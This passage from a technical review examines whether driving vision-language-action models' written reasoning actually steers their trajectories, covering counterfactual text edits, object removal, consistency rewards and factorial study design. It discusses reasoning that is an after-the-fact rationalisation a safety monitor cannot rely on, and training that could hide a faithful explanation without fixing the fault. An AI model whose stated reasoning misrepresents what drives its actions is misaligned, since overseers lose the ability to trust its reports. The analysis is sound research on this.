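A model can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2024) studies models that learn concepts and apply traffic rules to them, usually with labels only for the actions. Since a red light and a pedestrian both require stopping, a model can predict "red light" for both and never choose a wrong action in training. This error, called a reasoning shortcut, becomes dangerous when the rules change. If an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, a model that predicts "red light" for a pedestrian will not stop for the pedestrian.

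On SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA, a model with fixed traffic rules had an action F1 of 0.80 but a concept F1 of 0.49. Its action F1 fell to 0.62 under the ambulance rules. A concept bottleneck trained with about 700 concept-labeled examples had a concept F1 of 0.61 but an action F1 of only 0.60. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low action score to the bottleneck's single linear final layer, which is too simple for the traffic rules.

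According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general way to prevent such shortcuts. Their follow-up, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), found that existing methods often fail to learn the right concepts even with several other remedies combined. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports some success on BDD-OIA with prototypes, which tie each concept to a few labelled examples. BDD-OIA has labels for all 21 reasons, so researchers can check whether a model's "red light" concept matches actual red lights, but a concept that passes this check can still leak.

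## Driving models that write out their reasoning

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) is a language model that also receives camera images. It outputs a trajectory along with text about the scene, which it writes freely rather than choosing from a fixed list of reasons. In the street scene, it might write "Slow down because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb" and then output a path along which the car brakes. Most people who read the sentence will assume that it influenced the braking. The most direct way to test this is to change the sentence and see whether the path changes too.

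### How the text can reach the trajectory

A language model produces its output as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or other units) and computes each one from all the tokens before it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving VLA that treats a scene as one such series: first the images, then the car's recent motion, then the reasoning, then the trajectory. With x for the images and motion, c for the text and a for the trajectory, the probability of an output is

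p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | c, x)

The last term, p(a | c, x), lets the text c affect the trajectory a. But it also depends on the images x, so the model can compute the trajectory directly from them. If training leads it to do only that, p(a | c, x) is the same for every text, and the reasoning has no influence on the trajectory even though the model writes it first. A true concept bottleneck has no direct path from the images to the trajectory.

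Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models with three different links between text and trajectory. In AutoVLA, the series simply continues after the text with action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement of the car. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, have a separate action network, which generates the trajectory from the internal state of the language model. ORION has the narrowest link. Its language model answers several questions about the scene, and the planner then receives the internal vector of a single planning token instead of the text. The text can affect ORION's trajectory only through what that vector has absorbed from it. (One sentence of the paper has "ACCION" in place of ORION. The work cited there is the ORION paper, and Tang, Zhang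 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, also list it as ORION.)

Tang and colleagues warn that text can be a rationalisation after the fact when a separate planner or action network produces the trajectory. The training texts do little to prevent this. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's annotators and automatic tools labelled recordings of real drives with decisions from a list of 15, such as yielding or changing lane. They then explained each decision using only the preceding seconds of video, leaving out vague factors such as sunny weather. These labels are more careful than those in earlier datasets, but they explain what the recorded driver did. A model that imitates them learns to write what an annotator would write about a driver, regardless of what its own trajectory depends on.

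### Training with and without reasoning

According to Manalu and colleagues, an earlier study by Song and colleagues (2025), *More than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images, and background information supplied as text. The models could still plan well without the reasoning, and even without the images, but they planned worse without the background text. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning is a by-product and does not determine the model's decision.

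The experiment can't establish whether a particular model's driving depends on the text it writes, because each comparison is between two separately trained models. Suppose one model brakes because it wrote "pedestrian ahead", while another, trained without text, learns to brake from the pixels. If they drive equally well, the comparison finds no benefit from reasoning, even though changing the text would change what the first model does.

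The result without images also raises doubts about the test scenes. On a recorded drive, the car's speed and route are often enough to predict the next few seconds, so a model may score well on planning while understanding little of the scene, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

### Five edits to the written reasoning

Manalu and colleagues kept each trained model fixed, let it produce its text, and replaced that text before the model computed the trajectory. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset from NVIDIA. Suppose a truck has stopped on the right side of the lane, and the model's text is "Nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right." The edits would look like this:

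| Edit | Text that replaces the original | How the researchers make it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) | Remove the text |
| Filler | Full stops and line breaks | Match the length of the original |
| Mistake | "Nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left." | A language model rewrites the decision |
| Negation | "The way is clear, so there is no need to move over." | A fixed template |
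| Swap | "Speed up to keep pace with the car ahead." | A sentence from another scene |
| Paraphrase (control) | "Move slightly left, as a truck is in the way on the right." | A language model rewords the original |

The paraphrase is necessary because any change in wording can shift the trajectory a little, even if the meaning stays the same. For an edit T in scene s, the paired effect is

Δ(T, s) = D(a with T, a with the original text) − D(a with the paraphrase, a with the original text)

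D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. (The researchers also report the distance between the end points, which ranks the models and edits in much the same way.)

In a simplified version of the truck scene, the trajectory has three points. If the mistake moves them by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 metres, the average shift is 0.7 metres. If the paraphrase moves them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 metres, the average is 0.2 metres, so the paired effect is 0.5 metres. To compare models, the researchers also blank all the cameras and measure how far the trajectory moves. If it moves by 2.5 metres, the paired effect is 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

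The table gives the average paired effects in metres, with the share of the blank-camera effect in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19%) | 0.393 (17%) | 0.012 (1%) | 0.196 (8%) | 0.016 (1%) | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.022 (1%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.107 (4%) | 2.41 |
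| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (26%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.037 (1%) | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (7%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.101 (3%) | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0%) | 0.098 (3%) | 0.475 (14%) | 0.639 (19%) | 0.600 (18%) | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to missing text than to text with the wrong meaning. ORION's trajectory moves slightly less when the text gives the opposite decision than when only the wording changes. Text with the wrong meaning does have some effect on AutoVLA. AutoVLA shows the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes can't easily explain it. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds substantially to all three changes in meaning.

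If deleting the written reasoning changes a model's trajectory a lot, that doesn't mean the model uses the content of the text. For a model that normally writes its reasoning first, missing text may be as unusual an input as a grey patch is for an image network, and that alone could shift the trajectory. This explanation is weaker for AutoVLA, which, according to *Alpamayo-R1*, can choose between reasoning first and acting directly.

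Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and driving is weak, since no change in meaning reaches a fifth of the blank-camera effect. This comparison is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how far the trajectory should move. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the text changes from "keep going" to "stop", gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would separate the old and new trajectories by an average of about 13.5 metres over 6.4 seconds. If the text changes from a half-metre nudge to the left to one to the right, the two paths are never more than a metre apart sideways. An average effect of 0.64 metres could therefore mean that Alpamayo-1.5 follows most of the altered nudges or that it ignores most of the altered stops. The researchers already labelled the decision in each text, so averages for each kind of decision would help to show which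 is happening.

The distances also have no direction, so a car that swerved left when the text changed to "nudge right" would count as responding to the text. Subtracting one distance from another can also understate an effect. If new wording moves a point 0.3 metres forward and new meaning moves it 0.4 metres sideways, the point moves 0.5 metres in total, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.2 metres for the effect of meaning instead of 0.4.

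### The two Alpamayo models

Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as having the same architecture and differing only in their last stage of training, so comparing them looks like a natural experiment on training. Alpamayo-R1 learned by imitating examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training favours those with high scores.

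NVIDIA's documents confirm these two descriptions. The research paper *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement-learning stage that improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. But the downloadable weights did not go through that stage, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (the model's new name), the documentation for the published code. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo-1.5 went through it.

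The documents also list other differences, so the last stage of training is not the only thing that changed:

| | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (language model + action network) | 8.2 billion + 2.3 billion | 8.2 billion + 2.3 billion |
| Starting language model | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Reasoning texts in training | 700,000 | 3 million |
| Public datasets in training | None listed | 17 |
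| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Follows written navigation instructions | No | Yes |

*The figures come from the model cards, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).*

The last row offers another explanation for the results. NVIDIA prepared Alpamayo-1.5 to adjust its trajectory to commands such as "turn left in 200m". Learning to follow written commands could by itself make the trajectory more sensitive to any text, including the model's own reasoning.

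Some evidence bears directly on reinforcement learning, but it concerns the quality of the text and trajectory rather than the text's influence on the trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) compares versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The training often made the trajectory more accurate even when an annotator judged the text to be no better, or worse. To isolate its effect on the link between text and trajectory, someone could apply reinforcement learning to Alpamayo-R1, for which NVIDIA has published the code, and repeat the edits. NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super also outputs reasoning and trajectories, but these experiments did not include it.

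### Removing the object that the text names

Editing the text doesn't test whether it describes the scene correctly, so Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images. They found the object named as the reason in each model's text, traced its outline in every frame and camera view, and corrected the outlines by hand. An image-editing network then filled the gap with plausible background and removed shadows and reflections, which avoids the main fault of grey patches. Five people rated the results an average of 4.61 out of 5 for realism and completeness. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. It left out ORION because few DriveLM scenes had a single removable object that a model's text would name.

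After the removal, each model produced new text and a new trajectory. The new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still there. That is reassuring, but it is an easy test, because an ordinary image caption would also leave out a truck that is no longer visible.

The trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. When the truck was removed from the images, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not count them. One possible cause is that they left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to steer around the truck, that record would still contain the start of the manoeuvre, and the model may continue it.

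They also checked whether unedited text matched the trajectory that came with it. Where the text named a left or right movement, they looked at which side the trajectory ended on:

| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

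By this measure, the Alpamayo texts predict the direction no better than chance. But the measure suits turns much better than nudges. NVIDIA defined a nudge for its annotators as a temporary movement, after which the car returns to its original lane if it has crossed a lane line. A car that nudges left around a truck and then follows a bend to the right will end up on the right, as it should. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be fairer.

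AutoVLA's high scores are just as easy to misread. Its text and trajectory agree about nine times in ten, although the edits showed that the meaning of the text has little effect on the trajectory. They probably agree because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the trajectory can follow from it without either affecting the other.

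### One scene with contradictory reasons

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the stronger conclusion that driving VLAs generate text and trajectories in parallel. Their benchmark mainly tests whether models understand what affects a car. It divides the visible things in a scene into active ones, whose absence would change what the car is doing; dormant ones, which could soon start to matter; and distractors. For a car crossing a junction, a green light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a parked car off to the side is a distractor.

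The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these roles and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light. The best of 13 models, ten of them driving VLAs, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (about −0.1), which Chembu and colleagues take as evidence that language and planning are separate. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the text any one of them writes affects its trajectory.

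Their claim about parallel generation is based on a smaller experiment with a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five contradictory texts: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They also hid the camera images, the motion history or both. If the text affects the model's driving, the five trajectories should diverge.

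| Model | Images and motion visible | Only images | Only motion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | No effect | No effect | Some effect | Clear effect |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Two general-purpose models showed no effect when they had images, and produced meaningless trajectories without them. Removing all the reasoning but keeping the images and motion barely changed Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory and changed OpenREAD's only slightly.

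When the images are hidden, OpenREAD's trajectories follow the injected text. The text must therefore be able to affect the trajectory, so "in parallel" can't be literally true of this model. The images outweigh the text when both are available.

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 are harder to reconcile, because Manalu and colleagues found that all three changes in meaning affected it. Their average effect of 0.64 metres could come from the trajectory moving by 3.2 metres in one scene out of five and not at all in the others, so Chembu and colleagues may have picked a scene where the text doesn't matter. They also used nuScenes, which has two labelled frames per second, while NVIDIA mainly trained Alpamayo-1.5 on images taken ten times per second and tested it only in that setting. But it is odd that the text had no effect even when the model had no images or motion to rely on. The injected text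 may never have reached the action network. Manalu and colleagues guarded against problems of this kind by first passing each model's own text through the same procedure.

The word "parallel" therefore fits some models better than others:

| Model | Link from text to trajectory | Response to changed text |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Action tokens follow the text | Mostly to missing text, less to its meaning |
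| Alpamayo-R1 | Separate action network that can use the text | Clear for one change in meaning out of three |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Separate action network that can use the text | Clear for all three across 349 events, none in the single scene |
| ORION | One planning token | Small, and mostly to missing text |
| OpenREAD | Exists, since the text has an effect without images | None while images are available |
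| OmniDrive | None: the planner does not use the reasoning | Not tested |

Manalu and colleagues considered OmniDrive and two other models but left them out because there was no link to test. OmniDrive is the only model in the table with a parallel design. The other models in the table have a link, which they use to different degrees.

### What a weak link proves

If changing the text doesn't change the trajectory, the text did not produce it. Correcting a mistake in the text therefore won't necessarily correct the car's path, and a safety monitor that reads "slowing down" can't rely on the car to slow down.

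But the text can give the right cause even if it doesn't affect the driving. Suppose an internal feature responds to the pedestrian and separately produces both the word "pedestrian" and the braking. Editing the text would not change the braking, but a passenger who reads it still learns the true reason. The reasons from a side-by-side model can be right in the same way. Researchers can test whether the reason is right by removing the pedestrian from the scene and checking whether the trajectory changes.

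| | Removing the named object changes the trajectory | Removing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the text changes the trajectory** | The object matters, and the text may pass on its influence | The text can steer the car, but gives the wrong reason |
| **Changing the text does not** | The text names a real cause without being one | The text neither steers the car nor names a real cause |

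An object can also matter even if removing it doesn't change the outcome. With a pedestrian in front of a red light, for example, the car should still stop for the light if the pedestrian is removed, so the right-hand column needs to be read with some caution.

A strong link is also limited as evidence, because every change in meaning that Manalu and colleagues made altered the stated decision. A model could do well on their test by following "nudge right" and ignoring everything after "because". Changing only the reason would test the explanation itself, but the results would be harder to interpret, because slowing down for a pedestrian and for a speed bump may require nearly the same path.

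It is also unclear whether a car should act on altered text. If the cameras show a green light and an empty road, it would be a mistake to brake because the written reasoning mentions a red light. A model that gives more weight to its cameras than to its text may be safer, but its text is then a less reliable account of its decisions.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Developers can also try to strengthen the link through training. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that estimates whether two steps of a driving model's output fit together. Their planner produces a description of the scene, a justification, a decision such as "yield" and then a trajectory. The critic checks five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. Reinforcement learning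 then maximises the average of

−(trajectory error) + sum over the five pairs of λ × log(probability that the pair is consistent)

The trajectory error is the average distance in metres from the human driver's path, and λ sets the weight of each pair. If λ is 1 and the critic's probability for one pair rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward rises by log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59, the same increase as from a 0.59-metre drop in trajectory error.

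Google's Gemini model labeled the critic's training data. On 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The finished critic had a balanced accuracy of 87% (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs).

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, starting each time from the same model and changing only the reward. One baseline rewards a small trajectory error alone. Another uses a vision-language model as a judge of whether the text matches an expert's reasoning. A third rewards reasoning from which the final answer is predictable, and a fourth swaps in reasoning from other outputs to see what difference it makes. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

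| Reward | Trajectory error, m | Consistent overall, % | Decision fits trajectory, % | Justification fits trajectory, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Match with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Predictable answer | 5.55 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
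| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

Compared with rewarding low trajectory error alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but increased trajectory error by 3.7%. A small increase in error is expected when training has a second goal. On about 15,000 American scenes, consistency rose from 47.4% to 64.8% and error from 3.75 to 3.86 metres. Pinocchio's consistency was only 3.9 points higher in Germany and 2.4 points higher in the United States than that of the baseline rewarded for matching expert reasoning, which had slightly lower trajectory error on both sets.

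Gemini also scored the finished planners, so Pinocchio's planner had trained on an imitation of the model that scored it. SOB had the same problem with its simplification degree. This overlap could account for a lead of two to four points, but it is less likely to explain the whole gain of 18 points, since the planner trained to match expert reasoning also improved a great deal.

Foutter and colleagues call the reward a measure of faithfulness, but they prove only that a perfectly faithful planner would pass all five checks. They acknowledge that a planner could pass every check and still compute its trajectory without using the text. The proof also depends on a strict definition of a faithful planner, in which each step uses only the previous one and the trajectory depends only on the stated decision. Like the concept "left" in CCW-Net, a decision such as "turn right" is too vague to steer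 by. A usable planner also has to take the geometry from the images, so it could compute the trajectory directly from them and ignore the text.

Checking the description against the scene can penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose a planner brakes because it has wrongly detected a stopped car, and its text is "stopped car ahead". There is no stopped car, but the text correctly gives the planner's reason for braking, which an engineer needs to find the fault. A critic that compares the text with the images would mark it as inconsistent. Training could then remove the sentence without correcting the false detection.

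Tying text to trajectories may also make a model worse at answering questions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the language model it started from. OpenREAD, which has a separate reward for correct answers, scored only 2.3 points below its starting model. Chembu and colleagues hypothesize that NVIDIA's reward for consistency ties the reasoning to familiar driving patterns. However, Alpamayo-1.5's score is below what guessing would achieve, so some of the loss may come from answers in the wrong format, which the benchmark counts as errors.

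Foutter and colleagues also tested whether consistent reasoning helps in unusual situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then to judge whether the text and the trajectory were appropriate responses to the hazards.

| Planner | Text responds, % | Trajectory responds, % | Both respond and fit together, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
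| Match with expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trajectory error | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

The paper reports the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but the percentages correspond to only five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo-1.5. With Pinocchio, the text responded in 12 scenes and the trajectory in 21. If the two were independent, both would respond in about four of the 66 scenes by chance (12 × 21 ÷ 66 ≈ 3.8).

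## How to design a study that separates the factors

Most of the comparisons so far change two or more things at once, such as the architecture and the explanation method. A factorial experiment avoids this by training a model for every combination of the factors' values. A researcher can then isolate the effect of one factor by averaging over the others, and can also check whether that effect depends on them.

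### The 135 models

The experiment below covers the four factors that Zhang and colleagues left open in 2024.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | Which of three actions are available; curvature of the path; speed |
| Architecture | ResNet; the same ResNet with an attention mask; vision transformer |
| Loss function | Driving term only; driving term plus simplification term; driving term plus feature-diversity term |
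| Explanation method | Grad-CAM; integrated gradients; occlusion; RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output |

Three tasks, three architectures and three losses make 27 combinations. Training each one from five random seeds produces 135 models, and applying four explanation methods to each produces 540 sets of explanations. With 200 test scenes, that is 108,000 heatmaps.

The study includes the speed task because Zhang and colleagues expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability in tasks where every object matters. The three architectures should have about the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. The simplification term needs labelled objects, so the other models should learn from the same labels through a task such as counting vehicles.

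### Main effects and interactions

A main effect is the average effect of changing one factor. An interaction is present when that effect depends on another factor. These faithfulness scores are invented:

| | Driving term only | With simplification term | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |

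The main effect of the loss is +0.20. The main effect of the architecture is zero, since both rows average 0.55, but the architecture still matters because the transformer scores lower than the ResNet without the simplification term and higher with it. Changing one thing at a time from the plain ResNet would show a gain of 0.10 from the loss and a drop of 0.10 from the transformer. Adding these effects gives a predicted score of 0.50 for the combination, but its actual score is 0.70.

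How well an explanation method performs can depend greatly on the network. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the brightest pixel of the heatmap for ResNet-50 fell inside the object's bounding box in 98% of images with Grad-CAM and 92% with integrated gradients. For the larger EfficientViT, it did so in 55% of images with Grad-CAM and 90% with integrated gradients. Neither method is better in general, so a study that used only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about the networks.

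*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations of two factors in simulated driving. The first factor is the type of planner, either a point estimator, which outputs a single plan, or a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a plan step by step and so can produce different plans for the same scene. The second is whether the plan is a trajectory, with positions at fixed times, or a path with separate speeds. The table gives driving scores.

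| | Trajectory | Path and speeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimator | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 1.0 | +5.4 |
| Diffusion | 80.7 ± 3.0 | 81.8 ± 1.5 | +1.1 |

The planner with both changes has the highest success rate, 59.4%, so Holtz and colleagues call the changes complementary. However, its driving score is 81.8, and it would be 86.1 if the gains from the two changes added up, so the gains partly overlap. The size of the overlap is uncertain. Assuming three runs per average, the 4.3-point shortfall has a standard error of about 2, which reflects the simulator's randomness but not differences between training runs.

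### A mixed-effects model

Ordinary regression would treat the 108,000 heatmaps as independent, which they aren't. All 800 heatmaps from one trained model share whatever is peculiar to that training run, and all 540 heatmaps of one scene share its difficulty. A mixed-effects model includes both kinds of variation:

y = μ + T + A + L + M + (TA + TL + AL + TM + AM + LM) + TAL + u + v + e

Here y is the score of one heatmap and μ is the overall average. T, A, L and M are the effects of the task, architecture, loss and explanation method. The terms in brackets are the interactions between pairs of factors, and TAL lets the interaction between architecture and loss differ from task to task. These are fixed effects, meaning that the study estimates a value for each. The effects of the training run (u) and the scene (v) are random, meaning that the study estimates only how much they vary. The remaining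 error is e.

Suppose the average score of a design varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the study has enough scenes to make other errors negligible. The last column shows the smallest true effect that the study would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Models in each average | Standard error | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One architecture against another | 45 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
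| Whether a loss helps one architecture more than another | 15 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| Whether that difference changes with the task | 5 | 0.051 | 0.14 |

With one training run per architecture, the standard error would be 0.057 no matter how many scenes the researcher added. Explanation methods are easier to compare because all four explain the same model, so its peculiarities largely cancel out.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used mixed-effects models to analyse an experiment with planted watermarks. It fitted separate models for each explanation method and each factor, so it did not estimate interactions. The results show why effect sizes matter more than significance. One difference had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ but accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in the heatmaps.

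### Cutting the cost

A fractional design includes only some of the combinations. The one below uses nine, a third of the full design, which requires 45 models at five seeds per combination. Each loss (1, 2 or 3) appears once with every task and once with every architecture.

| | ResNet | ResNet with mask | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 |
| Curvature | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 1 |
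| Speed | Loss 3 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |

This fractional design can estimate the main effects only if the interactions among task, architecture and loss are negligible. Suppose the loss makes no difference and every combination scores 0.50, except transformers predicting curvature, which score 0.80. Each loss would average 0.53 in the full design, but in the fractional design loss 1 averages 0.60 and the other two average 0.50. Loss 1 seems better only because it is the loss used with transformers predicting curvature. Adding seeds or scenes would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

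This is a poor risk because the branches of SOB interacted. Keeping two values of each factor instead of three gives eight combinations and requires even fewer models, 40 in total. Every interaction remains measurable, but the dropped values go untested. Training all 27 combinations with two seeds takes 54 models, but the standard errors are about 1.6 times as large as with five. There is little reason to drop explanation methods, because applying another one requires no training.

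### What earlier multi-factor studies varied

| Study | Factors varied | Held fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Planner type, form of the plan, resolution of the planner's input, amount of training data | Task | Driving |
| Nishankar and colleagues | 8 networks, 13 explanation methods | Task, images | Heatmap quality |
| Clark and colleagues | 3 kinds of training data, watermark present or absent, 5 explanation methods | Architecture, loss | Importance on the watermark |
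| Poolpol and colleagues | 7 explanation methods, 4 ways to remove image regions | Task, network | Faithfulness |

None of these studies crosses the task or the loss with the other factors. Nishankar and colleagues also ran the benchmark with a single seed and used publicly available trained networks, which may differ in training as well as architecture.

Among driving studies, Holtz and colleagues come closest to separating the factors. Their planners read a grid of features representing the surroundings from above. Hiding the left and right edges of the grid raised the driving score from 66.9 to 72.4, and then merging each block of 4 × 4 cells raised it to 82.6. In this simulator, they didn't test merging without hiding the edges, so the results can't show whether the two changes interact.

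They also published attention maps, which became simpler after the changes. In one scene before the changes, the planner attended strongly to a red traffic light but still ran it. They did not score the maps, so the study doesn't show whether the simpler ones were more faithful.

Such a study also needs to account for the amount of training data, at least by holding it fixed. Holtz and colleagues found that the point estimator was slightly better with little data, but the diffusion planner overtook it with more. A comparison of architectures on a few hundred clips might therefore give a different result on a few hundred thousand.

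### Keeping the comparisons fair

Every task should use the same clips, because otherwise a difference in explainability between the steering and speed tasks could come from emptier roads in one dataset. Each clip should be labelled with the available actions, the path's curvature and the speed.

The study needs to apply the same explanation methods to every architecture. Choosing a different method to suit each network would mix the effects of model and method, as the SOB experiments did. Of the 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested, 11 worked on all eight networks, while the two based on attention worked on only one. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends RISE as a control because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. RISE still isn't neutral, since some architectures may process partly hidden images better than others.

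**Accuracy.** Comparing accuracy across tasks with different units requires a common scale, such as the share of the possible improvement over a constant answer that a model achieves. On BDD-3AA, where always answering "available" scores 0.68, SOB's macro F1 of 0.741 becomes (0.741 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. Even on a common scale, planners with similar accuracy on recorded drives can differ in how well they drive. In experiments by Holtz and colleagues, two planners scored 66.9 and 82.6, although their planned trajectories were on average 1.45 and 1.43 metres from the recorded ones. A study that matches planners on recorded drives should therefore also test them in closed loop.

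Comparing designs on whole curves of faithfulness against accuracy is safer than matching single models. Suppose design X has an accuracy of 0.30 and a faithfulness score of 0.60, while design Y has 0.25 and 0.70, so neither is better on both. If lowering the weight of Y's explanation term moves it to 0.30 and 0.65, Y is more faithful at equal accuracy. Tracing each curve requires training a model at each of several weights. Using saved versions from one training run takes less compute, but it mixes the effect of accuracy with that of training time.

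**Confidence.** Deletion scores depend on the starting response, so the study should compare predictions with similar confidence or rescale the scores for each model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) rescales scores for text classifiers to show how far an explanation is from the best possible score. After rescaling, the best explanation method still scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another on the same long reviews. The paper suggests that the second model may fit the method's assumptions less well, so even this difference may not be due to the model alone.

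**Seeds.** Training runs, random masks and simulated drives are separate sources of variation, and repeating one doesn't measure the others.

**Outcomes.** The main score shouldn't appear in any of the losses. The simplification degree would automatically favour the models trained with the simplification term.

### Planting a cue

Nobody knows for certain what a heatmap should show for a real image. Researchers can create a known answer by adding a cue to the training data. For the speed task, they could paste a small blue marker beside the road in 80% of the clips with slow driving and 20% of the others. A control group of models would train with the marker in half of each kind of clip, so the marker would not be correlated with speed.

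Before looking at any heatmaps, the researchers must check that the models learned the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did this by adding the cue to images that a classifier had not assigned to the cue's class, then counting how often the prediction switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue tested. For a model that predicts speed, the equivalent measure is the average change in predicted speed when the marker appears.

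Adebayo and colleagues then compared the heatmaps with one that marks only the cue, which is the correct heatmap for a model that relies on the cue. The table shows the structural similarity when the cue was a hospital tag pasted into the image.

| Explanation method | Bone age: model relies on tag | Bone age: normal model | Dog breeds: model relies on tag | Dog breeds: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
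| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

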